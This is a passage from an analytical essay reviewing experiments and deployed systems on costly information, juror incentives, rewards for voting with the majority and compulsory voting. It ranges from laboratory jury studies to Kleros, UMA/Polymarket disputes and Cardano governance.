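| 3, must vote | 0% | 47% | 50.0% | 68.8% |
| 7, must vote | 0% | 38% | 50.0% | 69.0% |

For groups of three that must vote, Großer and Seebauer also list an equilibrium in which 61.5% of members buy a signal, so they count the observed 47% as too few. That equilibrium appears to be a miscalculation, because their formula calculates the other members' votes as if the buyer's own signal were certain to be right. A signal is worth exactly its price if the other two members guess, and less if they sometimes buy signals too. On the corrected figures, subjects bought more signals than predicted in all four treatments.

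Larger groups also ended up with more information, again contrary to the theory. When abstention was allowed, groups of seven bought 1.9 signals on average and groups of three bought 1.05. Individual members bought somewhat less often in the larger groups, but the difference was not statistically significant. Another sign of free riding was that subjects who had not bought a signal in the previous round were less likely to buy one if the others had voted in large numbers in that round and mostly for the right side.

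So the groups did not lack information by the theory's standard. Yet groups of three that could abstain were right less often than predicted, and groups of seven bought more than twice the predicted number of signals but were barely more accurate as a result.

Uninformed subjects voted about 40% of the time in groups of both sizes, even though abstaining was free and, by the logic of the swing voter's curse, they should have abstained. More than half of the subjects voted while uninformed at least once. Informed subjects almost always followed their signals, as predicted. A typical group of seven therefore cast about two informed votes and two random ones.

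### How much the uninformed votes cost

Großer and Seebauer recalculated each result with every uninformed vote replaced by an abstention. The table compares these recalculated results with two other benchmarks for the rounds in which subjects could abstain. The gain is each member's average points after paying for signals, minus what she would get if nobody bought signals.

| | Right (groups of 3) | Gain (groups of 3) | Right (groups of 7) | Gain (groups of 7) |
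|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 62.0% | 15.3 | 66.0% | 25.3 |
| Same purchases, but the uninformed abstain | 65.4% | 22.1 | 74.4% | 42.2 |
| One member buys and decides alone | 75.0% | 41.7 | 75.0% | 46.4 |
| Everybody buys | 84.4% | 43.8 | 92.9% | 60.9 |

Whether uninformed votes or too few purchases of information reduced accuracy more depends on the benchmark. Subjects bought at least as much information as equilibrium predicts, so uninformed voting must explain why groups of three were less accurate than predicted. But relative to a group in which everyone buys information, the lack of purchases reduced accuracy far more than uninformed voting did.

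But unlike abstaining, buying a signal costs money. In groups of seven, abstention by the uninformed would have added 16.9 points per member, and buying all the remaining signals would have added another 18.7, so the two problems were almost equally costly. In groups of three, missing purchases were still clearly more costly, at 21.7 points compared with 6.8 for uninformed voting.

The recalculation assumes that subjects would have bought the same number of signals, but they might have bought more or fewer if they had known that uninformed colleagues would abstain. Still, seven people with access to cheap evidence did worse than one of them would have done alone.

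### Making everybody vote

At a price of 12.5%, the Cologne subjects bought more information under compulsory voting, although in theory they should have bought none. Purchases rose from 35% to 47% in groups of three and from 27% to 38% in groups of seven. In groups of three, the difference was significant only in the second half of the sessions, so it may partly reflect which voting rule subjects had played under first.

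Compulsory voting made groups of three significantly more accurate but made little difference to groups of seven. When voting was compulsory, groups of seven bought nearly twice as many signals as groups of three but were right only as often, because more than 60% of their votes came from people who had no signal.

Meyer and Rentschler found something similar. At a low price, subjects bought more information when they had to vote than when they could abstain, as predicted. At a medium price, where the theory predicts the reverse, there was no significant difference. They point out that uninformed subjects voted even when they were free not to, which makes information less valuable under voluntary voting too.

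This explains why compulsory voting might not harm learning, but not why it helped in Cologne. People who must vote may simply dislike casting a vote they know is a guess.

### Mistakes, embarrassment or hunches

Uninformed voting did not steadily decline with practice in the Cologne experiment, so inexperience probably does not fully explain it. Großer and Seebauer suggest that some subjects never recognized the harm in voting at random. Others may have voted to hide that they had not bought a signal. The group learned how many votes each side had received, so an abstention largely revealed that someone had not paid for a signal, and other members might retaliate by not paying either. Some people may also take pride in having voted.

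*Ignorance and bias in collective decisions* (Elbittar, Gomberg and colleagues, 2017) offers a different explanation. Its experiments in Mexico City used committees of three or seven members, who could abstain. A signal was correct with probability two thirds, and each member had her own price for one, drawn at random between zero and 10% of what a right decision was worth to her. Some committees decided by majority. Others used what the paper calls unanimity, where option A won unless every vote cast was for B.

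The predictions were:

| Committee | Members who buy | Committee right |
|---|---|---|
| 3, majority | 56% | 67% |
| 7, majority | 39% | 71% |
| 3, unanimity | 44–46% | 63–64% |
| 7, unanimity | 22–25% | 63–64% |

As predicted, members bought more information under majority rule than under unanimity. But they bought less than the theory predicts, and many voted without buying any. Some cast uninformed votes for option A under unanimity, where A already had the advantage. Members who voted without information also tended to be those who rarely bought it.

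Elbittar and colleagues think these people had hunches. Both options were equally likely to be right, but a member who feels sure that A is right this time sees no point in paying for a signal and no reason to abstain. The paper fits a model with such members to the data and estimates that they made up about 40% of the subjects in three of the four treatments. It also estimates that every subject had a 20–25% chance of choosing at random.

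Hunches of this kind could seriously harm committees' decisions. In an example where half the members have them and nobody makes random mistakes, the rate of buying information under majority rule falls from 56% to 38% in committees of three and from 39% to 24% in committees of seven. The unbiased members buy more, but not enough to make up for the others. The smaller committee is then right 60% of the time. Elbittar and colleagues put the larger one at 51%, but their assumptions seem to imply about 60% for it too.

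The link between voting uninformed and not buying information is the best evidence for hunches, because several rival explanations do not predict it. Members who failed to notice that they could free ride would buy too much information. Members who especially disliked losses would buy too little, but would then abstain. Members who intended to vote anyway, out of pride or embarrassment, would have more reason than others to buy information, since it would replace a harmful guess.

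The Cologne data also provide slight evidence for this. Uninformed subjects gave about 55% of their votes to the colour that had not been right in the previous round, as if it were now due. This is the gambler's fallacy, which would give anyone who believes it a hunch about which colour is right in every round.

Carelessness could still explain the same pattern, since a bored subject might click past the offer of a signal and then click on a colour. The model's random mistakes don't fully capture this because the model assumes that all subjects make them equally often. Bhattacharya and colleagues report that in an earlier draft of their paper, the hunch model fit the noisy-signal sessions better than mistakes alone but worse than mistakes combined with risk aversion. Paying subjects to state how likely they think each option is, before they decide whether to buy, would be a more direct test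 than inferring their beliefs from their votes.

In an earlier laboratory study, uninformed voters did mostly abstain, as the swing voter's curse predicts. Elbittar and colleagues point out that informed voters in that experiment knew the truth for certain. When signals are noisy and perhaps nobody has bought one, it is much less obvious that a guess could do harm.

### Asking for a vote and paying to cast one

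The formula for the private gain from learning does not include how the vote came about. Tyran and Mechtenberg (2016), in *Voter Motivation and the Quality of Democratic Choice*, studied groups that could either hold a vote or leave the decision to an expert. According to Bhattacharya and colleagues, subjects bought more information when they could first petition for a vote than when the experimenters imposed one. People who have asked for a say may feel responsible for using it well. A petition might also change what members expect of one another, an explanation that would fit more easily into the standard theory.

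*Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation* (Salahshour, Shabani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the cost falls on voting rather than information, and there is no right answer to discover. Online groups of five paid into a common pool over 25 rounds, and the experimenters doubled the money. In 58 of the 76 groups, members voted on whether to reward those who had paid in more, reward those who had paid in less, or share equally. Each member had 10 units of money per round, and a vote cost 0, 1 or 3 units.

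Members abstained 2.4% of the time when voting was free, 26.7% when it cost 1 unit and 40.0% when it cost 3. Those who still voted mostly kept rewarding the generous, so abstainers could rely on them to do it. At the highest cost, abstainers received 1.84 units more per round than the voters in their own group. When abstaining had paid well in one round, more people abstained in the next.

Free riding was therefore much easier to see in Salahshour and colleagues' experiment than in Pittsburgh, where purchases hardly fell over 25 rounds. One likely reason is that free riding was more profitable. That experiment charged up to 30% of a member's money for the round, and the advantage of abstaining showed up repeatedly in the payoffs. A Pittsburgh student who stopped buying 8-cent signals saved only a few cents on average, which was hard to notice when winnings were either a dollar or nothing.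 But the two experiments differ in so many other ways that this comparison is only suggestive.

### Small groups, small stakes and signals for sale

The largest groups that bought information had thirteen members, and each vote in them was still pivotal about 18% of the time. These experiments can therefore test free riding, but they provide little evidence about rational ignorance in an electorate of thousands.

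The stakes were also low. In Cologne, a right decision was worth 25 euro cents to each member, and a signal cost about 3. A member who overbuys at those prices loses almost nothing, whereas a juror who reads a long file unnecessarily loses a day. Over-purchase might well shrink if the loss were that large, and the fall to 27% at the highest Pittsburgh price suggests it would.

Buying a signal is also a poor model of studying a case. The subjects clicked once and received evidence of known precision, whereas a juror has to keep concentrating, can give up halfway, and may not know how reliable her impression is. Subjects in a laboratory have little else to do, and they may find drawing a ball more entertaining than waiting for others to draw theirs. That could be why some students kept buying at 25 cents, a price at which even a person deciding alone would lose money.

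Every subject in the jar and committee experiments earned more when the group was right. The subjects who bought so much information therefore had a stake in the verdict, and there is no reason to expect outcome-neutral jurors to buy as much.

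## Experiments in which people are paid to agree or to vote

Few experiments have paid people to agree with one another. The best-known ones gave participants the evidence for free, so they test honesty rather than effort.

### Announcing verdicts one after another

Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, gave each participant a private signal about which of two states a random draw had selected. The participants then announced their decisions one at a time, in random order, and each knew all earlier announcements.

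The first group of participants earned money for being right themselves, which can make copying sensible. Suppose signals have a precision of 0.75 and the first two people announce "red". A third person who saw "blue" counts two signals for red and one for blue, so red is still 75% likely and she announces red too. Everybody after her is in the same position, and their announcements no longer reveal their signals. Economists call this an information cascade. Hung and Plott observed such cascades, as earlier experimenters had.

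Cascades became much rarer when pay depended on whether the majority of the announcements was right. This fits the theory of pivotal voting.

The third scheme, the closest of the three to a majority-contingent reward, paid people more for siding with the majority than for being right. Substantial cascades appeared again. In theory, this scheme can lead people to stop revealing their signals from the second announcement onwards. Someone whose signal contradicts the first announcement thinks both states equally likely, so even a small reward for conformity can lead her to copy it. In a group of seven with a signal precision of 0.75, the majority is right 92.9% of the time if everyone follows their own signal, 89.2% if people copy only when the evidence favours it, and 75% if they all copy the first person.

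People also copied each other when they were paid only for being right, so the conformity reward cannot fully explain the cascades. The comparison with the second scheme is more useful because payment depended on the majority in both schemes, but people revealed more of their evidence when the majority had to be right. The experiment tests only how people publicly report signals they already have.

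### Trick or treat

Jurors who vote simultaneously can still learn, over many cases, to give the same answer. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues looked for this coordination in an online experiment with nearly 2,000 workers.

In the game, players were children trick-or-treating at a house that was equally likely to be type A or type B. Type A gives out gummy bears 80% of the time, and type B gives out M&M's 70% of the time, so a candy indicated the right type of house 75% of the time on average. Each player privately received one candy and told a clown which kind it was, truthfully or not, but did not have to name the type of house.

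The clown paid each player according to how her claim compared with the others' claims. Players stayed in the same group for 20 or 30 rounds. They could not talk, but they saw a summary of the others' past claims. Each player received a fixed dollar plus her average reward as a bonus.

| Payment rule | Reward if all are truthful | Reward if all make the same claim | Games that ended in pooling | Games that ended in truth |
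|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 players, match one other; M&M's pay more | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | about 46%, on M&M's | about 5% |
| 3 players, match one other; both pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36%, on gummy bears | under 4% |
| 4 players, breaking unanimity pays | $0.90 | $0.80 | under 5%, three against one | none |
| 4 players, unanimity pays badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | under 2% | none |

Under the first rule, M&M's was the obvious answer to pool on, and the share of games in that equilibrium rose from 8% to about 46%. The second rule removed the difference in pay, but many groups pooled on gummy bears instead. A candy is a gummy bear 55% of the time, and some players wrote afterwards that they had chosen gummy bears for this reason. So a slightly uneven prior was enough for strangers to pool on the same answer, at least when they had 20 rounds to do so.

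The last two rules largely prevented pooling but did not make players truthful. Under the third rule, more than half the players made nearly random claims. Gao, Mao and colleagues suggest that the rule may have been too complicated for these players to settle on a strategy. Under the fourth rule, by the end, about a quarter of players were claiming M&M's regardless of their candy, though few whole groups did so.

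Another 411 people played alone for a flat $0.90 a round. Two thirds of them were truthful throughout, compared with 15% to 20% of players under the first, third and fourth rules. Comparing players is fairer than comparing the shares of truthful games in the table, because a game counts as truthful only if every player is. If two thirds of players were truthful, all three members of a group would be truthful only about 30% of the time.

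Gao, Mao and colleagues conclude that agreement payments may do harm when telling the truth is about as easy as scheming. But their comparison changed both how players were paid and whether they saw other players' claims. The players on flat pay saw none, so they had no one to coordinate with. A fairer test would have put them in groups and shown them the same summaries as the players paid for agreement.

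Seeing the candy also took no effort. A flat fee may be enough to make people report what they already know, but not to make them read a file. The experiment therefore tests how people report and which equilibrium they choose, but it does not show whether agreement payments are worth their risks when information takes effort to acquire.

Some studies of related payments have had better results. Gao, Mao and colleagues cite a 2012 survey by John, Loewenstein and Prelec, in which psychologists admitted to questionable research practices more often when a scoring rule called the Bayesian truth serum determined their reward. The respondents were told only that the rule rewarded truth-telling and came from a paper in *Science*, not how it worked. The survey is therefore evidence that people are more honest if they believe that honesty pays, but it does not show what they would do if they had studied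 the rule and found an equilibrium that paid more.

### When evidence takes effort

In *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), participants had to put in effort to get evidence. The experiment recruited 210 students online for ten tasks. In each task, a participant saw two boxes of yellow and blue balls, one of which was the "actual" box, and had to pick one. Before picking, she could count the zeros in a grid of ones and zeros, and if she counted correctly, she saw one ball drawn from the actual box.

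One group received a flat £3.25. A second group also gained 20 pence for each right pick and lost 20 pence for each wrong one. The third group's bonus depended only on other people's picks, under a rule called peer betting. It pays a participant the percentage of people who picked the same box, minus the percentage that everyone expected beforehand.

Suppose people expect 60% to pick the left box and 40% to pick the right. If 82% pick left, each of them earns 22 pence and everyone else loses 22 pence. If only 55% pick left, each of them loses 5 pence despite being in the majority, and those who picked right gain 5 pence each. Peer betting therefore avoids the problem that a reward for agreeing with the majority has when the prior is skewed.

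Many participants counted zeros even for a flat fee. Paying for accuracy raised the share of tasks in which they counted by 23 percentage points. Peer betting raised it by 16 points, or by 14 after adjusting for the participants' characteristics and the tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the 16-point increase runs from 5 to 27 points, so peer betting probably had an effect, but its size is uncertain.

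This is the most direct evidence that paying people according to their peers' answers can make them acquire costly information. The incentive was also small. In one of Baillon and colleagues' examples, a draw is worth about 8 pence to a participant under either bonus scheme, though under peer betting this assumes that the others also draw and follow what they see.

The experiment is a weaker test of pooling. In theory, if everyone gives the same answer, peer betting cancels all the bets, so perfect pooling pays nothing. But near-perfect pooling can pay very well. If 95% of participants in the example always picked the left box, each member of that majority would earn 35 pence without counting anything. Participants had little opportunity to discover this because they did not see one another's picks between tasks. The trick-or-treat players did see past claims, and many of them pooled.

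In a second study, a British survey about breaches of Covid-19 guidance, Baillon and colleagues found that more people admitted to breaches under peer betting than under a flat fee. The survey tested both recollection and honesty, but nobody could check the answers, so the higher rate of admission is only indirect evidence of truthfulness.

### The combination nobody seems to have tested

No published experiment appears to combine costly signals, a majority vote and a reward for siding with the majority. Hung and Plott rewarded people for siding with the majority but gave them free signals. Baillon and colleagues charged for signals, but nothing was decided by majority, and siding with the majority did not guarantee a reward. The laboratory juries in the previous section bought signals and voted, but their pay depended on being right.

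An experimenter could easily run such an experiment by repeating the Pittsburgh jar experiment with groups of three and paying a dollar to each member who votes with the majority, whichever jar is the right one. Suppose signals have a precision of 0.7 and cost 5 cents each. If the other two members buy signals and follow them, it is worthwhile for the third to do the same, because a signal raises the chance of winning the dollar from 71% to 79%. Each member then keeps 74 cents on average, whereas each would keep the whole dollar if all three voted "red" without buying.

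The experimenter could then vary whether players see past votes and whether they also earn something for a correct verdict. Varying the reward would be particularly useful because it would test whether a stake in the verdict keeps real groups from pooling.

### Paying people to vote

A designer can also pay people a fee for voting, regardless of how they vote. The fee gives a juror who doesn't care about the outcome no reason to learn, but one who does care may learn more if she is going to vote anyway.

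Shineman (2016), in *If You Mobilize Them, They Will Become Informed*, tested this idea in a real city-wide election. She surveyed the same people before and after the election and made an intensive effort to get some of them to vote. Those people also became better informed about what was on the ballot. Shineman concludes that encouraging people to vote need not make voters less informed, because people's knowledge is not fixed.

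This test of information acquisition has the advantage of taking place outside a laboratory. It is less clear how much of the effect came from the incentive to vote, because an intensive campaign may also make an election seem more important or remind people that it is taking place.

An earlier experiment found little effect. Loewen, Milner and Hicks (2008), in *Does Compulsory Voting Lead to More Informed and Engaged Citizens?*, studied 121 students during the 2007 provincial election in Quebec. All of them could earn $25 by completing one survey before the election and another after it, but one group also had to vote to get the money, so losing it worked like a fine for abstaining.

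According to The Wilson Quarterly (2009), the two groups did not differ significantly in knowledge, and neither discussed politics more than the other. There was slight evidence that students who had to vote followed the news more closely. A fuller report, *The Paradox of Compulsory Voting* (Milner, Loewen and Hicks, 2007), concludes that making young people vote does not necessarily make them more attentive to politics or more knowledgeable about it.

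This result is weak evidence against an effect, because the experiment was small. With about 60 people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about half a standard deviation, which would mean that the average student who had to vote knew more than 69% of those who did not have to. The payment also could not change the behaviour of students who would have voted anyway, and the race was unusually close, with three parties competing to form the government.

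The two studies may therefore be compatible. Shineman's campaign was more intensive, and she measured knowledge of the particular election, which people who expect to vote have the most reason to acquire. Still, a research summary from the University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government finds little evidence that compulsory voting makes people more informed or engaged, so Shineman's result may be an exception.

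The price of information may also matter. Meyer and Rentschler fitted a model of voters who make mistakes to their results at low and medium prices. The model predicted that at a higher price, subjects would buy less information if voting was compulsory. When Meyer and Rentschler ran new sessions at such a price, subjects did buy more information when they could abstain. A payment for voting is thus most likely to encourage learning when useful information is cheap.

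### Fines for staying at home

In Peru, where voting is compulsory, the government reduced the fine for abstaining. León (2017), in *Turnout, Political Preferences and Information*, ran a field experiment that varied what people knew about the reduction. Telling them that the fine had fallen by 50% lowered turnout by 2.6 percentage points, and telling them that it had fallen by 75% lowered turnout by 5.3 points.

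The people who stayed at home tended to know less about politics, hold centrist views and value voting less. The theory of strategic abstention roughly predicts this, but they may also have cared less about the result. León's experiment tests who votes when the fine changes, so it does not show that a larger fine makes anyone learn more.

Gonzales, León-Ciliotta and Martinez (2022), in *How Effective Are Monetary Incentives to Vote?*, studied the same reform across the whole country and found a smaller effect on turnout than in the field experiment. GlobalDev, a blog on development research, reports that turnout fell by half a percentage point for each reduction of 10 soles (about $3) in the fine. In the working-paper version, the researchers add that almost 90% of the extra votes produced by a slightly larger fine are blank or invalid. Among 10,000 registered voters, a fine 10 soles higher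 would therefore produce about 50 more votes, of which only about five would be valid.

Unlike the subjects who had to vote in Cologne, Peruvians who do not want to choose can avoid the fine by leaving the ballot blank. The fine therefore adds few uninformed votes to the count, but it also produces few informed ones.

A jury that fined absent members but accepted blank votes might see a similar result, unless it also paid a bonus for voting with the majority. The bonus would give members a reason to guess rather than vote blank.

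## Deployed systems that pay jurors for siding with the majority

Two online systems, Kleros and UMA, have for years asked people to study a case and paid them for voting with the winning side. No one seems to have tried this in a laboratory. Kleros is a court for private disputes, and UMA settles contested bets. Both run on blockchains, so the votes and payments are public.

### How Kleros works

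Kleros hears disputes about, for example, insurance claims, freelance work and whether an entry in a list of real people is genuine. Kleros describes most of the procedure in an undated FAQ:

1. Anyone who wants to serve buys Kleros's own token, PNK, and stakes some of it in a specialised court, which means locking it up as a deposit.
2. When a dispute arrives, a program draws jurors at random. A person's chance of being drawn is proportional to her stake, as the Kluwer Arbitration Blog (2023) explains, and one person can fill several seats.
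3. The jurors vote before a deadline and write a short justification, which the other jurors see only after the vote. They cannot abstain, and anyone who misses the deadline loses part of her stake.
4. Anyone can appeal by helping to pay for a new jury, which has about twice as many members as the last one (3, then 7, then 15).
5. After the final ruling, the jurors in each round who voted for it share that round's fees and the deposits of those who voted against it.

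A juror's pay therefore depends on the final ruling, which may differ from her own jury's.

The court opened in 2018. The FAQ lists more than 1,000 cases and 760 active jurors, but these figures are probably old, since Caragiannis and Schwartzbach already reported more than 1,000 cases in 2022. Kleros (2025) reports that a new version of the court, then in testing, reached 100 cases in September 2025. The FAQ says that the court has ruled fairly in several controversial cases, but it doesn't say how often jurors agree or how often appeals overturn a ruling.

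### Whether guessing loses money

Kleros cannot check whether jurors have looked at the evidence. It relies on their stakes, and its FAQ claims that jurors who vote at random lose money on average and eventually leave.

Whether they do depends on the size of the deposit. In the court that decides who is a real person, a juror on the Gnosis blockchain earns 6 xDAI (about $6) per vote and stakes 1,200 tokens on it, according to a guide by Kleros. Suppose she tosses a coin on a jury of three, nobody appeals, and her two colleagues are attentive with a precision of 0.75. There are three possibilities:

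- She agrees with both colleagues (31.25%) and earns $6.
- She disagrees with both (31.25%) and loses her deposit, D.
- Her colleagues disagree with each other (37.5%), so she is in the majority either way. She and the other winner share three fees and one lost deposit, which gives her $9 + D/2.

A juror who guesses earns $5.25 − D/8 on average, where D is the dollar value of her deposit. She loses money only if the deposit is worth more than $42, which corresponds to a token price of 3.5 cents.

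Skipping the file may still pay less than reading it. An attentive juror on the same jury earns $6 on average, and attention adds (6 + D)/8 dollars, where D is the dollar value of the deposit. That is $6 if the deposit is worth $42 but only $2 if it is worth $10. The reward for reading the file therefore rises and falls with the token's market price, which is unrelated to the file's length.

Voting for the answer that usually wins works better than tossing a coin. If nine rulings in ten go the same way, a juror who always votes that way matches the ruling 90% of the time. Ignoring redistributed fees and deposits, she loses money on average only if the deposit is more than nine times the fee. Kleros' *Uncommon answers* considers setting different fees and deposits for each answer, much like the unequal bonuses that theory requires when the prior is skewed.

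The FAQ lists only three courts that hide votes while voting is under way, so jurors in the others can presumably copy earlier votes.

### How appeals reward a dissenter

Appeals give jurors a reason to vote against the majority in their round. If only one juror in a round votes for the side that eventually wins on appeal, that juror collects all the fees and lost deposits for that round. Nethermind, a blockchain engineering firm, calls this the "lone voice of reason" effect.

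Suppose a juror reads the file and concludes that the defendant is innocent, but expects her two colleagues to vote "guilty" without reading it. Let f be the fee, and let r be the probability that an appeal ends in an acquittal. Compared with voting "guilty", voting "innocent" gains her 3(f + D) if the appeal succeeds and costs her f + D if it does not. She should dissent if

3r > 1 − r,

which means that r must be above 25%. If the winners did not share the losers' money, r would have to be above 50%. The sizes of the fee and the deposit cancel out.

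Tying jurors' pay to the outcome of any appeal improves on paying them for agreeing with their own jury, which never rewards a lone dissenter. But appeals cost money, and Nethermind notes that the cost rises so fast that parties usually won't appeal or will do so only a few times. The jurors who hear an appeal also need a reason to read the file. They are paid by the same rule, and in the last round no further appeal can overturn the majority and reward a dissenter.

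### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

In 2015, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described a way to bribe jurors who are paid for siding with the majority. The briber promises that anyone who votes for the wrong verdict and ends up in the minority will receive the usual reward, P, plus a small extra amount, epsilon. The method is therefore called the P + epsilon attack.

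Take the earlier example of three outcome-neutral jurors and a bonus of 0.80 for voting with the majority. The defendant is guilty, and a briber who wants an acquittal promises 0.85 to any juror who votes "innocent" and is outvoted. One juror's pay is then:

| Her two colleagues | If she votes "guilty" | If she votes "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
| Both vote "guilty" | 0.80 from the court | 0.85 from the briber |
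| Disagree | 0.80 from the court | 0.80 from the court |
| Both vote "innocent" | 0 | 0.80 from the court |

Voting "innocent" never pays a juror less than voting "guilty" and often pays more, whatever she expects the other two to do. If all three jurors reason this way, they acquit, the court pays all of them and the briber pays nothing. He only has to convince them that he has 0.85 to spend, since at most one juror can be outvoted. They also have no reason to read the file, because the bribe makes "innocent" the better-paying vote regardless of the evidence.

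If two jurors vote for the truth anyway, the attack fails and the briber owes 0.85 to the third if she took the offer. Like pooling, the attack works best on jurors who do not care about the verdict.

Under Kleros's payment rule, the briber needs more money to back his promise. On a jury of n whose ruling may be overturned, a lone honest juror could win n fees (f) and n − 1 deposits (D), while a bribed juror would lose her own deposit. To outbid this, the briber must promise each juror n(f + D), or n²(f + D) in total. With a fee of $6 and a deposit worth $42, the total is $432 for a jury of three, $10,800 for a jury of fifteen and $46,128 for a jury of thirty-one. He would lose this amount if every juror in the round took the bribe and a later jury overturned the ruling. If the bribe works in every round, he still pays nothing.

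The FAQ mainly discusses a different attack, buying more than half of the staked tokens, which it estimates would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Even at $100 million, the attacker would pay an average of 26 cents per token if all 765 million tokens in the FAQ's total supply were staked, and more if fewer were. Kleros argues that the price would climb steeply as the attacker bought. As a last resort, users could move to a copy of the system that leaves out the attacker's tokens, but this does not work against a briber who owns no tokens.

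### UMA and Polymarket

Polymarket is a website where people bet on real events. If somebody challenges the proposed outcome of a contract and a second challenge follows, holders of UMA's token vote on it, with one vote per token. The majority decides who wins the bet, and those who voted with it do better financially than those who voted against it. About 230 contracts entered the dispute process in April 2026, less than 1% of the total, according to figures relayed by CoinEx.

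Kleros draws jurors at random, but UMA lets anyone with enough tokens vote on any dispute, including one she has bet on.

In March 2025, Polymarket ran a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal proposed by President Trump. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution*, the market settled on "yes" although the two countries had reached no agreement, and a large token holder's votes helped keep that result. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused to issue refunds.

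A larger dispute followed in 2026 over whether Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin, would sell any by May 31. The Defiant put the amount in dispute at $85 million. The answer had already come out as "no" twice, and The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that 98.6% of the voting power backed "no" in the final vote. Many traders were still furious, and one analyst accused large holders of using ambiguous rules to protect their own bets.

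A 98.6% vote is much weaker evidence that a ruling was reasonable here than it would be in most courts, because the votes are so concentrated. The Defiant cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes in most disputed markets. In CoinEx's figures, which cover three years and more than 6,400 voting addresses, nine addresses supplied about half of the voting power and were almost always on the winning side. This is unsurprising, because when those nine agree, their side wins, and smaller voters who want the reward have reason to follow them.

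*Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that the Journal also found that some voters had bets on the markets they were judging. A reward for agreement may be too small to matter to these voters. Suppose a voter has staked $10 million and loses 0.1% of it, or $10,000, if she votes for the losing side. If she also has $100,000 riding on the wrong answer, voting for it is worthwhile whenever her votes raise its chance of winning by more than ten percentage points.

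Some of these disputes are about the meaning of a word, with no hidden fact for jurors to discover. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports that the market was stuck in June 2026 because an interim agreement might not count as "permanent". Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes an argument over whether Polymarket's own American site was "live" once a small group of testers could use it. Condorcet's model does not fit such cases well, because more study need not bring voters closer to the same answer. When a contract is ambiguous, the only useful question for a voter may be what the others are likely to decide. The Oxford Law Blogs (2026) point out that both Kleros and UMA expect voters who want the reward to ask that question.

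In August 2025, UMA limited who may propose answers to Polymarket questions to a list of approved addresses, which should reduce careless proposals but leaves disputes to the token holders. Polymarket is also testing a system that would let some markets use other sources of answers, according to *Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets* (Smith, 2026), an automatically generated article that nobody reviewed. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports on a lawsuit that alleges the existing process is open to manipulation.

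### Cardano's unpaid representatives

Cardano is a useful comparison because its representatives vote without built-in pay. They decide on spending and software changes using voting power that holders of its currency, ada, delegate to them. Beccuti and Schneider designed a reward for these representatives, but Cardano has not adopted it.

Cardano's *Governance Stakeholder Incentivization* calls this reliance on altruism a significant risk. *Optional DRep Compensation*, a separate Cardano proposal, would let people donate part of their staking income to their representative. It says the community has not agreed on whether representatives should be paid at all. Such a donation might reward a reputation for diligence, but it doesn't depend on which side wins.

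In August 2026, a group asked for 4.2 million ada to study the options. Its request, published by CardanoCube, included 333,333 ada for a trial of how representatives respond to real payments and whether they game them. The trial would have provided rare field evidence. The request needed the support of 67% of the representatives' voting power but had 1.7% when it expired in September. DRepTalk's *Ikigai's ₳103,000 reimbursement goes unpaid for the third time* quotes one representative who thought incentives were necessary but objected to "the price of studying it".

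Turnout looks high or low depending on how it is measured. According to DRepTalk's *Cardano Governance Analytics*, the representatives who took part in the twelve decisions up to late November 2026 held a median of 70.4% of all representatives' voting power. Representatives hold only 34% of all delegated power, however, and almost all the rest is assigned to a default option that always abstains, so about 24% of delegated power is typically used to vote. Of the 847 representatives who hold any power, around 130 to 140 vote on a typical proposal.

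Six representatives usually cast half of the votes. In theory, a few well-informed people can decide better than a crowd of barely informed ones, so this need not make decisions worse. But much depends on whether those six study the proposals and stay in the role. Two representatives, who together held 11% of the representatives' voting power, planned to step down on November 30, according to DRepTalk's *EMURGO and Yoroi plan to deregister as DReps on 30 November*. By mid-November, the number of representatives who had voted in the previous two months had fallen to 196, the lowest since January 2025.

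Other blockchain organisations do pay their delegates. *Lessons in Decentralized Governance*, a post on Cardano's forum, reviews programmes at Arbitrum, Uniswap and ENS and concludes that payments made delegates more active but did not spread power more widely. Some delegates did just enough to qualify for payment. Theory would predict this when delegates are paid for visible activity, but a review of three programmes cannot show what they would have done without the money.

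### How to find out whether jurors read the file

Kleros and UMA rarely learn the right answer, so even very high agreement among jurors is hard to interpret. If three-person juries were unanimous in 90% of cases, the jurors might be voting independently and each be right 96.6% of the time. They might also be voting for whichever side had written more, without reading the file, and each independently picking the other side by mistake 3.4% of the time.

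Successful appeals would be somewhat more informative, because in each one a second jury disagreed with the first. But people appeal only when they think it is worth the money, so appealed cases are not typical, and the second jury, like the first, is paid for siding with the final ruling.

The best evidence would come from planted cases, which are ordinary-looking disputes whose answers the organisers already know. Each verdict should be correct in half of the cases, and obvious cues, such as the longer submission or the usual verdict, should be wrong as often as right. Otherwise, jurors who all follow the same cue would pass the test. With twenty such cases, juries of three attentive jurors with a precision of 0.75 would get at least fifteen right 92% of the time. Juries that tossed coins would do so only 2% of the time, and juries that always gave the same verdict would get exactly ten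 right.

Organisers could also assign some of the planted cases at random to jurors on a flat fee, which would show whether rewarding agreement works any better. Records of which jurors opened the evidence, and for how long, would help distinguish jurors who did not look from those who looked and were mistaken. These checks need not be expensive. At $6 a vote and three votes per case, the jurors' fees for twenty planted cases would come to $360.
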